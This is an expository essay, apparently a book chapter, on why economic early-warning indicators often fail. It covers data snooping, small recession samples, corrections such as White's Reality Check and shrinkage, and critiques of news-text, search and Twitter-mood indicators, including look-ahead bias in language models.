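Suppose researchers have tried 1,000 useless indicators of this kind, all independent of one another. Each has a 0.99927 chance of missing at least one of the six crises. The chance that all 1,000 do so is 0.99927 raised to the power of 1,000, or 48%, which leaves a 52% chance that at least one catches all six. If the researchers also accept indicators that caught five of the six, they should expect to find about eleven in total.

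Fifty series, each with four possible thresholds and five possible warning windows, are enough to make 1,000 candidate combinations. Even a simple rule, such as "a ten-point fall in an expectations index means recession", requires choosing an index, a size of fall and a time limit. The combinations would overlap a good deal, which reduces the problem. If 1,000 of them were worth only 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one had a perfect record by luck would be 7%. But nobody knows how many independent combinations there are among skirts, songs, lipstick and everything else that people have compared with the economy since the 1920s.

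This is the danger of data snooping, which can happen without dishonesty. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, point out that a whole community can do it without noticing, because investors try thousands of rules over the decades, remember the ones that worked and forget the rest. Even a careful newcomer who tests only one famous rule is testing one picked from thousands for its past success. The same is true of folk indicators, which become famous because they once seemed to work. As an example of data snooping, the paper cites David Leinweber, an investment manager who searched a United Nations data disc for the best predictor of the US stock market and found butter production in Bangladesh.

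A perfect record over a few recessions also doesn't show that a genuine indicator is highly reliable. An indicator with a true hit rate of 61% would still catch six recessions out of six about 5% of the time, because 0.61 to the sixth power is about 0.05. So at the 95% level, six out of six is compatible with an indicator that misses nearly two recessions in five.

The yield curve's record looks weaker by the same arithmetic. It signaled all eight recessions, but that is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 69%, or 65% if the pandemic recession is excluded. Counting the 2022 inversion, recessions have followed eight of nine inversions, which is compatible with a true precision as low as 57%.

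### Forty-three months, three recessions

Researchers who test an indicator on three or four recessions usually report their sample size in months, which makes the evidence look much larger.

Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues, for example, forecast whether the economy will be in recession at any time in the next six months. From 1999 to 2025, the correct answer was yes in 43 months, which came from three recessions. The 2001 recession lasted from April to November, so the answer was yes in the 13 months from October 2000 through October 2001. The 2008–09 recession accounts for 23 months and the 2020 recession for seven.

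For most purposes, these 43 months contain only three independent episodes, meaning crises with causes of their own. An indicator that was on in March 2008 was very likely on in April 2008 too, and both months were part of one recession with one cause. An indicator that caught only the recession of 2008–09 would have a recall of 53% despite missing the other two, and one that missed only the pandemic recession would have a recall of 84%.

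A model's record can look much stronger when counted in recession months than in recessions. In a machine-learning study published in 2020, Alireza Yazdani trained a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees that each see a different random sample of the data. Yazdani (2026), *Machine Learning and Deep Sequence Models for US Recession Prediction*, reports that the model caught 100% of the recession months in the training data and 95% in a test period from 2007 to 2019. The model missed about one of the 18 recession months in the test period, but all 18 belonged to a single recession. Catching one recession out of one is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true hit rate as low as 5%.

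His 2026 update extends the test to 2024 and reports AUCs above 0.99. But he trained the new models on data up to March 2020, so the training and test periods overlap by 13 years. The training data included 19 of the 20 recession months in the test. The other was April 2020, when much of the American economy had shut down. The models also use figures from a month or so earlier to estimate whether the economy is in recession now, which is easier than forecasting.

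### Correcting for the search

The most direct remedy for data snooping is to count every indicator tried, including those that failed. A simple correction multiplies the chance of a lucky result by the number of indicators tried. In the example above, 0.0007 multiplied by 1,000 is 0.7, so a perfect record proves nothing. This correction is too strict when the indicators are similar, such as different thresholds for the same series.

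Sullivan and colleagues used a better method, White's Reality Check, to test rules for trading shares, such as buying when the price rises above its recent average. An earlier study had found that all 26 rules it tested beat holding cash. Sullivan and colleagues assembled 7,846 rules that investors could have used and ran every one on the Dow Jones average. The Reality Check shuffles the historical returns many times to see how well the best rule would do if none had any real merit, and the actual best rule has to beat that. Because the method applies each shuffle to all the rules, it allows for the similarities between them.

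Some rules survived the correction for the years 1897 to 1986. The economists then tested the rules on the next ten years, which the earlier study had not used. The best rule was no longer convincing, with a probability of nearly 12% that it had not beaten the benchmark. Even when a correction shows that a pattern in past data is unlikely to be luck, the pattern may not continue.

This remedy is harder to apply to recession indicators. Sullivan and colleagues had 27,069 days of share prices to reshuffle, while a recession forecaster has perhaps eight recessions. The correction also works only if the researcher can list what people have tried. Trading manuals made that possible for shares, but nobody kept a list of the songs and fashions that failed to match the business cycle.

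### More countries and more years

Another remedy is to find more crises. Pooling 20 countries gave Kaminsky and colleagues 76 of them, and it works well when the crises are separate events. When they arrive together, the extra countries add little. For a group of countries that are equally correlated with one another:

effective number of countries = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of countries and r is the correlation between any two. If r is 0.5, then 20 countries provide as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and 107 countries provide as much as 1.98. Adding more countries can't raise the total above two, or above five if r is 0.2.

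The 107 countries in 2008 therefore count as one episode for predicting when a crisis will come. Comparing them can still help show which countries are vulnerable, as Rose and Spiegel hoped, because severity differed among them. The same limit on predicting timing applies to the European data on conceptions and to political upheaval, since unrest can spread across borders.

Looking further back adds crises that are more likely to be separate. The NBER's list of US recessions starts in 1854 and contains more than thirty. But the United States had no central bank for the first sixty years of that period, and no national deposit insurance until the 1930s. People without those protections had different reasons to feel uneasy. Berg and Pattillo raise the same doubt about currency crises, since a model fitted to countries that restricted the movement of money may not work once investors can move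 it freely. Opinion data cover little of this earlier history, because the Michigan surveys began only in 1946. Changes in society may also be why the conceptions pattern didn't hold before 1988.

### Shrinkage and rare events

Statisticians can also make a model fit a small sample less closely. Shrinkage adds a penalty for large coefficients, so an indicator gets a large weight only if that improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Ridge regression pulls all the coefficients towards zero, and other shrinkage methods drop some indicators altogether.

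Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, combined shrinkage with an idea close to the signals method. They turned each of 122 monthly economic series into a flag that is 1 when the series is unusually weak by its own historical standards and 0 otherwise. They reasoned that recessions go with extreme readings, so the difference between a good month and a very good one is mostly a distraction. An earlier version of the idea dates from 2000, when Vladimir Keilis-Borok and colleagues adapted a method for predicting earthquakes to US recessions and sounded an alarm when enough of six indicators crossed their thresholds.

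The model used each flag's current value and its values three, six and twelve months earlier, which makes 488 coefficients. The first training period, 1960 to 1989, contained only five recessions. Without a penalty, a model that large could fit all five perfectly and still be useless for predicting later ones. Billakanti and Shin also chose the cutoff for "unusually weak" using only the years before 1990 and kept it fixed afterward.

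They tested the model on the 420 months from 1990 to 2024, of which 36 were in recession. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which guessing would earn 0.086:

| Model | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags, with shrinkage | 0.718 | 0.370 | 0.398 |
| The same series without flags, with shrinkage | 0.501 | 0.286 | 0.170 |
| The same series condensed into eight factors | 0.552 | 0.408 | 0.314 |

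The flags beat the ordinary figures at every forecast horizon, though the condensed series did better six months ahead. The gains came from recessions. A more flexible machine-learning model was slightly more accurate in expansions but barely reacted to the 2001 recession. Simply counting the flags worked much less well than weighting them.

Billakanti and Shin report that their forecasts contained information that the rival forecasts lacked, with p-values that mostly round to zero. Those p-values come from the 420 months, but the 36 recession months belong to only four recessions, and half of them to the one that began in 2008. The flags gave a higher probability than the flexible model just before all four. If the two models were equally good and the recessions were independent, that would happen one time in sixteen, or about 6%, so even a perfect score on four recessions cannot pass a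 5% test. The flags also scored better twelve months ahead than six months ahead, which is strange for a forecast and may show how much a few recessions can affect the scores.

Shrinkage keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, but it doesn't add any recessions to the sample. Billakanti and Shin chose the strength of the penalty using the same five recessions they used to train the model.

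### Writing the forecast down first

The strictest remedy is to publish the indicator, its threshold and its time limit before the outcome. Berg and Pattillo came close by using only models that economists had already proposed, and two of the three failed, which shows how much advance publication matters. Van Baardwijk and Franses did this fully with their 2010 forecast of ankle-length skirts.

Registering an indicator in advance greatly reduces the number of crises needed to test it. A useless indicator that is on 30% of the time has a 2.7% chance of catching three recessions in a row, so a researcher who names one indicator beforehand needs only three hits to pass a 5% test. A researcher who picks the best of 1,000 independent candidates afterwards needs nine. With a recession every six years on average, three hits take about 18 years and nine take about 54. The advantage disappears if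 1,000 people each register an indicator and only the most successful one gets any attention.

Publishing a warning can also change whether a crisis happens. Berg and Pattillo note that a government might act on a warning and prevent the crisis, which would make a good model appear to have failed. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* describes the opposite risk, that investors respond to the warning by selling the currency and cause the crisis. Warnings based on household mood could work the same way, if Katona and Keynes were right that gloom reduces spending.

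The main drawback of registering forecasts in advance is that testing them takes a long time. Arturo Estrella and Gikas Hardouvelis made the yield curve a standard recession predictor in 1991. It has had only four new tests in the 35 years since, including the pandemic recession and the inversion of 2022.

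## Newspaper text as an economic indicator, from the 1990s

Newspaper archives don't increase the number of recessions available for study, but they provide a measure of the public mood for almost every day of the record. They go back further than the Michigan surveys, and their text isn't revised after publication. Economists have built indicators from this text using increasingly elaborate methods, from counting a single word to querying a language model. This invented sentence shows what each method picks up: "The economy is not strong, but uncertainty over the tax plans in Congress is falling and a recession is unlikely." Most readers would find it mildly reassuring.

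### Counting the word "recession"

The French bank BNP Paribas traces the simplest method to a 1990s article that counted references to recession in the Washington Post and the New York Times. The Economist made the method famous as the R-word index, the number of newspaper stories in a quarter that use the word "recession". The index also counts stories that use the word while playing down the risk.

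In January 2008 The Economist wrote that its R-word index had pinpointed the start of recessions in 1981, 1990 and 2001, according to the extract in Naked Capitalism's *The Economist's "R-Word Index"* (2008). The index had begun to rise in the second half of 2007 and soared in the first weeks of 2008. A recession had just begun, but the NBER didn't announce it until December 2008.

The count did much worse as an early warning. In the St. Louis Fed's *National Economic Trends* (2007), the economist Kevin Kliesen plotted monthly counts from the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal back to 1964. The counts rose when growth was slow and peaked near the end of a recession or shortly after, so he thought they identified economic troughs better than peaks. The Wall Street Journal count jumped in March 2007, nine months before the economy peaked, but both counts were still at levels typical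 of an expansion. The yield curve had been inverted since August 2006.

The R-word index gave a false alarm in September 2011, as the next US recession did not come until 2020. *Media Increasingly Talking About Recession*, in the National Law Review, quotes The Economist's view at the time that the index, "if not foolproof", had a decent record. *The R-Word and the Legion of Doom*, a 2011 Risky Business blog post, found the index's rise more alarming because of that record.

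The index may have been picking up the euro area's recession, which began in late 2011, rather than one in the United States. By then The Economist was counting stories in the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, and a simple count doesn't separate stories about Spain from stories about Ohio. The change of newspapers also matters, because someone could keep trying different papers until the index fits past data.

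Salim Baz, Lara Cathcart and Alex Michaelides dealt with the first problem by dividing the number of Financial Times stories that mention recession by the number about the US economy, an index described in Imperial College London's *Does economic reporting affect business cycles*. A version that also counted "depression" was available on 1 April 2020 and was already very high for March. The Chicago Fed's activity index, which combines 85 monthly series, gave the same signal about three weeks later. That lead was useful, but much of the economy had shut down by 1 April, so most people already knew about the downturn.

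### Word lists and the next day's share prices

A word list can measure tone as well as subject. If a list marks "strong" as positive and "uncertainty", "falling" and "recession" as negative, the invented 20-word sentence has a pessimism score of (3 − 1) ÷ 20, or 10%. All four words are misleading out of context, because in the sentence the economy is not strong, uncertainty is falling and a recession is unlikely.

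Paul Tetlock, whose 2007 article made the method popular in finance, acknowledged this weakness. He gave the example of a sentence calling the economy "not strong" and another denying this. The two have opposite meanings but would get the same score because they share the same important words. The method works only if such errors mostly cancel out over many articles.

In *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, Tetlock scored "Abreast of the Market", a daily Wall Street Journal column about the previous day's trading, over almost 4,000 trading days from 1984 to 1999. A program sorted the column's words into the 77 categories of a psychological dictionary. He found the combination of categories that varied most from day to day, mainly words for negativity, weakness, failure and falling. He calculated each year's category weights from the previous year's columns to avoid look-ahead bias.

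The Dow Jones average did 0.081 percentage points worse the day after a column one standard deviation more pessimistic than usual. On $10,000 of shares that is about $8, compared with an average daily gain of roughly $5. Prices recovered nearly $7 of the loss over the following four trading days. As with the happy songs that briefly raised share prices, the reversal suggests that the column influenced or reflected investors' mood and contained little news about companies' real worth.

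A 1% fall in the Dow also made the next column more pessimistic. The column's effect on prices was much stronger in the 1990s than in 1984–91. Tetlock calculated that a trader who bought shares when the column was cheerful and bet against them when it was gloomy would have made 7.3% a year, but only 0.044% per trade, so dealing costs could easily wipe out the profit. His data cover 16 years with only one recession, too few to show whether pessimistic columns predict recessions.

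Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald later found that almost three-quarters of the words in company reports that the psychological dictionary counted as negative, such as "liability" and "depreciation", aren't negative in finance. They made their own list, but it doesn't suit newspapers well. Barbaglia, Consoli and colleagues (2024), in *Sentiment Analysis of Economic Text*, found that about half of its terms never appeared in 13 million newspaper articles and that it lacked "fall" and "rise".

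They therefore built a list of 6,670 words and scored each from −1 to 1, using the median of ten people's ratings. They compared it with three other lists on US economic news from 1980 to 2020. All four improved a model that estimated the chance of a recession three months ahead from the yield curve and an index of business conditions, and the new list improved it most. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they fitted and scored the model on the same period, which contains only six recessions, and chose the words partly from newspapers published in those years.

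The four measures of pessimism mostly moved together but sometimes disagreed sharply. From 2013 to 2016 the new list indicated optimism while the other three indicated marked pessimism. No recession came until 2020, so the optimism now looks correct, but a forecaster in 2014 would have had no way to choose between the two readings.

The San Francisco Fed's daily news sentiment index uses one of the other three lists. Adam Shapiro, Moritz Sudhof and Daniel Wilson merged several older lists and scored each word by how often it appeared in sentences that a separate program had classified as positive or negative. The new list matched people's ratings of 800 articles slightly better than the older lists did. They also found that output and consumption rose after unexpectedly positive news, much as other economists had found for consumer confidence. Barbaglia and colleagues tested how closely each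 list's pessimism followed the Michigan index from month to month. The San Francisco list had the weakest correlation, at −0.29, compared with −0.61 for Loughran and McDonald's. Whether this is a fault depends on the index's purpose, since a news index that matched the Michigan survey exactly would only provide the same information sooner.

### Choosing the articles and the words that count

A filter restricts the count to articles on a chosen subject. The best-known example is the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, which Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis published in 2016. It counts newspaper articles that contain "economy" or "economic", "uncertain" or "uncertainty", and a word connected with policy, such as "Congress" or "tax". An article that meets these conditions counts even if it reports that uncertainty is falling.

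Baker, Bloom and Davis found that jumps in the index foreshadowed declines in investment, output and employment. But the index responds to politics as well as to the economy. It rose sharply in August 2011, during a dispute over the US debt limit, a month before the R-word index gave its false alarm. The uncertainty index also tends to rise when the news is pessimistic. Its correlation with the pessimism measure from the 6,670-word list is 0.56, even though that list contains none of the words that Loughran and McDonald classify as expressing uncertainty.

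Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2022), in *Forecasting with Economic News*, combined a filter with a word list and grammatical analysis. Their program finds a term such as "economy" and scores only the words that grammatically depend on it, reversing the score when it finds a negation. In the invented sentence, "strong" depends on "economy" and is negated by "not", so if the list gave "strong" a score of 0.6, the sentence would score −0.6 for the economy. That score is reasonable for the first five words, but the program would ignore the rest.

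One study used 6.6 million articles from six US newspapers to build six indicators, covering the economy, unemployment, inflation, manufacturing, finance and monetary policy. It then used them to forecast four official series from 2002 to 2019 in a real-time test. The comparison model already contained three broad indices of economic and financial conditions.

Averaging the forecasts from the six indicators significantly improved predictions of industrial production, jobs and inflation, but the improvement for GDP wasn't significant (p = 0.14). The individual indicators were less convincing. Of the 24 tests (six indicators for each of four series), five were significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce two or three. The gains were also "episodic", meaning that news helped in some periods and added nothing in others.

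The same economists, Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan, repeated the work on a larger scale in *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data* (2024). They used 27 million articles from 26 newspapers in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, and machine-translated the non-English ones into English. One French sentence described France's worst recession since 1968 and went on to discuss Italy. The program ignored the part about Italy and scored France at −0.98, close to the minimum. But it also scored a rise in interest rates as good news, because it counts "interest" as a positive word.

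This was a harder test than the American one because the comparison model also included the European Commission's business and consumer surveys. The economists forecast GDP for each quarter from 2007 to 2019. News reduced the average squared error by more than 20% at some horizons, mostly from one to four quarters ahead. The averaged forecasts beat the comparison model in all five countries at the longer horizons.

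In France, Italy and Spain, however, most of the gain came during the recessions, and in Germany the indicator for the economy did best in the recession of 2011–13. This may still be useful, as with the consumer surveys, because forecasters most need help in recessions. But the five countries provide only about two independent episodes, the global crisis of 2008–09 and the euro crisis that followed. News about euro-area banks was unusually informative when those banks were the source of the stress, and such an indicator might have little to offer in a recession with a different cause.

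### Topic models

In all these methods the researcher decides in advance which words matter. A topic model finds the subjects itself. It treats each article as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. "Layoffs", "downturn" and "recession" tend to appear in the same articles, so the program groups them together, and a person then gives the group a name. It might attribute half of the invented sentence to a recession topic and half to a tax topic. It would record what the sentence is about and ignore whether the news is good. (Researchers also use topic models to forecast armed conflict.)

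The largest study of this kind on the US economy is *Business News and Business Cycles*, by Leland Bybee, Bryan Kelly, Asaf Manela and Dacheng Xiu. They fitted a topic model to about 800,000 Wall Street Journal articles from 1984 to 2017 and measured how much attention each topic received over time. Attention tracked a wide range of economic series and accounted for 25% of the variation in stock market returns. Adding news attention to a standard statistical model of the economy improved the model's forecasts. The 25% figure relates returns to news from the same period, so it measures how well news coverage describes the market, not how well it predicts it. The sample contains only three recessions.

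*News Sentiment as Leading Indicators for Recessions* (Huang, Rojas and Convery, 2018) used New York Times articles on the economy and the stock market from 1965 to 2017. The researchers fitted 30 topics to each month's articles. The topics were more alike in recessions because so many stories were about the downturn. The researchers multiplied a measure of how much the topics differed by a tone score based on a word list. They then compared each month's result with those of the previous two years, because the newspaper's general tone had drifted over the decades.

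The comparison model was hard to beat, with 15 factors that summarised 138 economic series, the Michigan index and a survey of purchasing managers. Adding news raised the average AUC from 0.949 to 0.956 for forecasts twelve months ahead and from 0.961 to 0.968 for six months ahead, but lowered it from 0.974 to 0.966 for one month ahead. These differences are small, and AUC makes forecasts of rare events look better than they are.

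Huang and colleagues also tested the model separately on 1965–81, 1982–98 and 1999–2017. For the first two periods, they trained it partly on data from later years, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. For the last period, they trained it only on earlier data, and news improved its forecasts three, six and twelve months ahead. That period included only two recessions.

### What companies write about themselves

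Company reports are another useful source of text because managers may know about falling orders before journalists do. Isler (2025), in *Words Matter*, analysed 766,847 annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed from 1994 to 2024. She measured how the balance of positive and negative words in the sections on results and risks had changed since the same quarter a year earlier, then combined the results into a weekly index that gave larger companies more weight.

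Isler used the index to forecast how bad the next quarter could be. The forecast is a growth rate that the economy should fall below only one time in twenty. The penalty for error is 0.95 for each percentage point that actual growth falls below the forecast and 0.05 for each point above it. If the forecast is −1%, growth of −5% gives a penalty of 3.8, and growth of 3% gives a penalty of 0.2.

| Quarters | Company text | Financial-conditions index | p-value |
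|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.889 | 1.296 | 0.077 |
| Recession | 12.996 | 14.735 | 0.251 |

The table compares company text with the Chicago Fed's weekly index of financial conditions. The figures are average penalties, so lower is better. Company text did better in both rows, but in recessions the difference could easily be chance.

Isler lists the recessions of 2001, 2008–09 and 2020, which together lasted 11 quarters, but the recession row almost certainly describes only the two quarters of the 2020 recession. The reports go back only to 1994 and each forecast needed 80 earlier quarters of data, so the first forecast could not have come much before 2015. The averages also don't fit 11 quarters. At an average of 13, the penalties for those quarters would add up to 143, and an overall average of 0.889 would then require about 160 quarters of forecasts, or forty years. Output fell at an annual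 rate of about 28% in the second quarter of the 2020 recession, so that quarter dominates the comparison.

A longer test would not have settled the matter either, because even a perfect record across three recessions would occur by chance one time in eight. Isler adds that financial conditions and the tone of company reports both worsen in a recession, so the gap between them narrows when the difference matters most.

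### Language models and look-ahead bias

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, would probably interpret "not strong" and "unlikely" correctly and rate the invented sentence as mixed or mildly positive. For scoring today's news, such a model is clearly better than a word list.

Testing a language model on old news is much harder, because the model learns from text written up to a cut-off date, which may describe what happened next. Suppose an economist gives a model an article from July 2007 about losses at a mortgage fund and asks whether a recession is coming. The training text includes many accounts of the 2008 crash, so a correct answer may come from those accounts rather than the article. Asking only for the article's tone doesn't remove the problem, because the word "subprime" became much more frightening after 2007.

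In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (2024), Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa tested for lookahead bias using events that nobody could have predicted from the information provided. When they gave a model pre-pandemic transcripts of companies' calls with investors and asked about the risks ahead, its answers included the pandemic. They found a similar bias when they asked it to pick election winners from the candidates' biographies. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably remove the bias.

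In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu asked language models for past economic figures. The models could sometimes give the exact values of major indicators from before their training cut-off dates, but not from after them. Telling a model to use only what people knew at the time didn't stop it from drawing on later information. Removing names from the text didn't solve the problem either, because the models could often identify the missing company from a few clues. The economists concluded that a successful forecast of a period covered by the training text is not evidence of forecasting skill.

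The proposed remedy for look-ahead bias is to train a model only on text that existed at the forecast date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), Songrun He, Linying Lv, Asaf Manela and Jimmy Wu built a series of such models, each with a later cut-off date than the last. They used the models to forecast the next day's share returns from financial news. They found the forecasts about as good as those of a much larger ordinary model, and so judged the bias in that task to be modest.

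That finding is encouraging for share prices but may not carry over to recessions. Very little text records how a particular share moved on a given day, but almost any collection of writing since 2008 mentions that year's crash. The remedy also takes a lot of work, since a test that starts in 1990 would need a new model for every year or so, and the early models would have far less digital text to learn from.

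The other way to get a clean test is to wait for the next recession, whose outcome can't be in the training text of an existing model. The last US recession was in 2020, so the training text of any current model describes every US recession that economists could test it on.

The older methods aren't entirely free of the same bias. People scored the 6,670-word list after the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, and may have judged some words more harshly as a result. But the list contains no information about when crashes happened, so the bias is probably much smaller.

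### Does the news lead the economy or report it?

Much of the evidence suggests that newspapers report downturns promptly but don't predict them. In the American and British newspapers used for the 6,670-word list, the number of phrases about the economy rose quickly when a US recession began and fell slowly after it ended, much as the unemployment rate does. Kliesen's counts of "recession" peaked even later, and the column Tetlock studied grew gloomier after the market fell.

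The European results seem to contradict this, since news improved GDP forecasts up to a year ahead. But a forecast made a year ahead isn't necessarily a warning before the recession starts. The euro-area recession that began in late 2011 lasted until early 2013, so news from December 2011 could improve a forecast for the end of 2012 by reporting a recession already under way. To show that news gives early warning, researchers would have to separately score forecasts made in the quarters just before each recession, and there are very few such quarters.

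News could also help cause a downturn. The economist Robert Shiller argues that stories about the economy spread from person to person and change what people do, so a wave of recession stories might make households and firms spend less. Counting such stories can't test this, because journalists write them when the economy is weakening anyway. The closest evidence in these studies is Tetlock's finding that share prices fell after a gloomy column and then recovered, but that concerns a week of trading. Barbaglia and colleagues found that news and surveys in Europe each helped predict the other. This could mean that each influences the other, or that both respond to the same events at slightly different speeds.

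News has its clearest advantage over official statistics, because it is available sooner. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about 30 days after the quarter ends. By then, newspapers have been reporting on that quarter for four months.

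## Search queries and social media, 2009 to 2019

Newspapers are quick, but they can report trouble only after a journalist notices it. Someone who loses a job may search for unemployment benefits that evening and complain on Twitter the next morning. Google and Twitter routinely record such activity for millions of people every day, while the Michigan survey pays interviewers to reach about 500 people a month. From 2009, economists and computer scientists tried to turn these records into economic indicators. Some of their early results were impressive, but most of those did not last.

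### Estimating the present from searches

Google Trends is a free service that shows how the popularity of a search term changes over time. In *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, and Choi (2009) claimed only that it may help estimate economic statistics before they are published, which economists call nowcasting. For example, official figures for March car sales come out around the middle of April, but searches for cars in the first weeks of March are visible almost at once.

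Varian and Choi said forecasters should judge search data by how much it improves the out-of-sample forecasts of the best model built without it. In a post reproduced in Resilience Alliance's *Using Google to predict the present*, they reported that search data improved estimates of current car sales, home sales, retail sales and travel. They hoped searches would also help identify turning points.

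Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues (2014) report in *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows* that searches in Google's "welfare and unemployment" category captured the rise in US unemployment at the start of the Great Recession, while searches in the "jobs" category captured it less well. This evidence comes from only one recession, and a forecaster in 2007 would have had to guess which category to watch.

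Nowcasting has lasted better than the other ideas in this section, partly because its aim is more modest. Varian (2023), in *Nowcasting with Google Trends*, reports that the original work has more than 3,000 citations and describes newer tools he developed with Steve Scott. Like any coincident indicator, though, a nowcast cannot warn of a recession that hasn't begun.

### The word "debt"

In *Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets Using Google Trends* (2013), Preis, Moat and Stanley claimed that changes in search volume come before changes in share prices. They tested 98 search terms, including "revenue", "unemployment" and "credit", against the Dow Jones average from 2004 to 2011.

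Each week, the trading rule compares the number of searches for a term with the average of the previous three weeks. If searches are above that average, the trader bets on a fall in the Dow for a week. If they are below it, the trader buys. With the word "debt", the rule would have gained 326%, compared with about 16% for holding the Dow. One explanation, in Science News' *Web searches for money words anticipate market moves*, is that the thought of losing money makes people anxious, so they look for information.

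But "debt" performed best of the 98 terms tested. Even if all 98 were useless and independent, there would be a 63% chance of at least one passing a test at the 1% level. The list also had the benefit of hindsight. According to Preis's website, the team downloaded the search data in April 2011, when it was widely known that debt had been central to the 2008 crisis. A trader choosing a word in 2004 might as easily have picked "terrorism" or "oil". The period also included one very large crash, in which any rule that happened to bet on falling prices could make a lot of money.

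Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, tested the idea with the kind of software that professional traders use. They found that random finance terms contained no more exploitable information than random terms for illnesses, classic cars and arcade games. This comparison is a good test for data snooping because there is no known reason why searches for a classic car should move the Dow. Other keywords, applied to suitable assets, did give robust profits. But their follow-up, *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?* (2014), found that results barely differed between trading on search data and trading on past prices.

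Preis himself told Science News that if many people learned that a search term was linked to the market, the signal could become useless or somebody could manipulate it.

### Twitter's calm and the Dow

The most famous claim of the period came from *Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (Bollen, Mao and Zeng, 2010), which reported 87.6% accuracy in predicting whether the Dow would rise or fall on a given day.

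In "Twitter mood predicts the stock market" (2011), Johan Bollen, Huina Mao and Xiaojun Zeng started from 9.9 million tweets posted between February and December 2008 and kept those in which people described their own state, with phrases such as "I feel" or "makes me". One program measured how positive the tweets were. Another, their own, expanded a 72-word psychological questionnaire into 964 terms and scored the tweets on six moods: Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy. They then tested whether each of these seven measures, at lags of one to seven days, improved a forecast of the Dow based on its own past.

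"Twitter Mood Predicts the Stock Market" (2011) reports 49 tests, covering seven mood measures at seven lags. Seven results were significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce about five. Five of those seven were for Calm at neighbouring lags, which use mostly the same data. The best result, for Calm at a two-day lag, had a p-value of 0.013. Multiplying that by 49 to correct for the number of tests gives 0.64. Multiplying only by the seven mood measures, because the lags overlap, still gives 0.09.

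The 87.6% accuracy given in the summary of "Twitter mood predicts the stock market" came from a separate exercise, in which a neural network was trained on data up to the end of November 2008 and tested on the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December. Using past prices and the Twitter mood measure Calm, the network was right on 13 days, or 86.7%. No number of correct days out of 15 gives 87.6%. Using past prices alone, it was right on 11 days, or 73%, so adding Twitter mood gained two correct days. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 73% would be right on 13 or more days out of 15 about one time in five.

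Calm alone was also the most accurate of the seven combinations of mood data that Bollen and colleagues tried. Adding Alert or Vital to Calm lowered accuracy to 60%, and adding Sure lowered it to 47%. They chose December because prices had settled and nothing unusual was happening. Those conditions are reasonable for a first experiment, but people need warnings when markets are unsettled.

The hedge fund Derwent Capital Markets hired Bollen and Huina Mao as consultants and raised tens of millions of dollars to trade on the idea. According to *Shy of the Character Limit* (Lachanski and Pav, 2017), the fund shut down in less than a year, and its assets sold at auction for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million. Funds close for many reasons, and this one said it would sell its indicators to day traders instead. But Steven Pav had calculated that anyone who could predict the Dow's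 direction with 86.7% accuracy would earn a risk-adjusted return far above that of any published market-timing strategy, and so would not need to sell indicators.

Others had failed to find the effect in later years, possibly because traders had read Bollen and colleagues' paper and eliminated the profits by trading on it. Lachanski and Pav ruled out that explanation by studying the same months as the paper. They bought tweets from Twitter using the same search phrases and estimate that they had about 90% of the original data; the rest had been deleted. They could not get the original mood program, and Bollen and colleagues did not meaningfully answer their questions, so they built their own measures of calm from lists of composed and anxious words. One of these measures looked much like the published series.

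In the original window of February to November 2008, the Twitter measure had some relation to the Dow, with a lowest p-value of 0.029. Adding the tweets from July 2007 onwards, which Bollen and colleagues had left out without explanation, raised the lowest p-value to 0.126. In forecasts of the 40 trading days from 4 November to the end of December, a simple model was right on 24 days without Twitter and 25 with it, while a more flexible model was right on 27 days without Twitter and 23 with it.

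This is not an exact replication. The original program could have detected something that word lists miss, but nobody outside the team can run it to check. Lachanski and Pav also found a problem that doesn't depend on the program. The published method for putting mood and share prices on a common scale compared each day with the days both before and after it. If Bollen and colleagues used the rescaled figures in their 49 tests, which the paper doesn't make clear, the tests had look-ahead bias.

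### Tweets as an opinion poll

A less ambitious idea was to use tweets in place of consumer surveys. In *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) took tweets from 2008 and 2009 containing the word "jobs" and, for each day, divided the number with a positive word by the number with a negative word. Smoothed over 30 days, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with Gallup's index of economic confidence and 0.64 with the Michigan index. They thought expensive polling could be "supplemented or supplanted" by such data, according to Research Live's *Twitter data mirrors opinion poll results, study finds*.

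Those were the highest correlations found by shifting the tweets in time. The best shift put tweets 20 days ahead of Gallup's survey but 50 days ahead of Michigan's, which is odd because both surveys measure roughly the same thing. A 30-day average also leaves only about 24 separate readings in two years. Over those two years, confidence mostly fell once and then partly recovered, and many unrelated things followed the same pattern.

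A team at Michigan and elsewhere had extended the result to 2011 and found an even higher correlation, 0.84, with the survey question about national business conditions. After that year it became small and negative. Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, set out to learn why. They first repeated the 2010 calculation on a different collection of tweets and got 0.65 for the Michigan index, almost exactly the original figure. Then they calculated it year by year:

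| Year | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the Michigan index | 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

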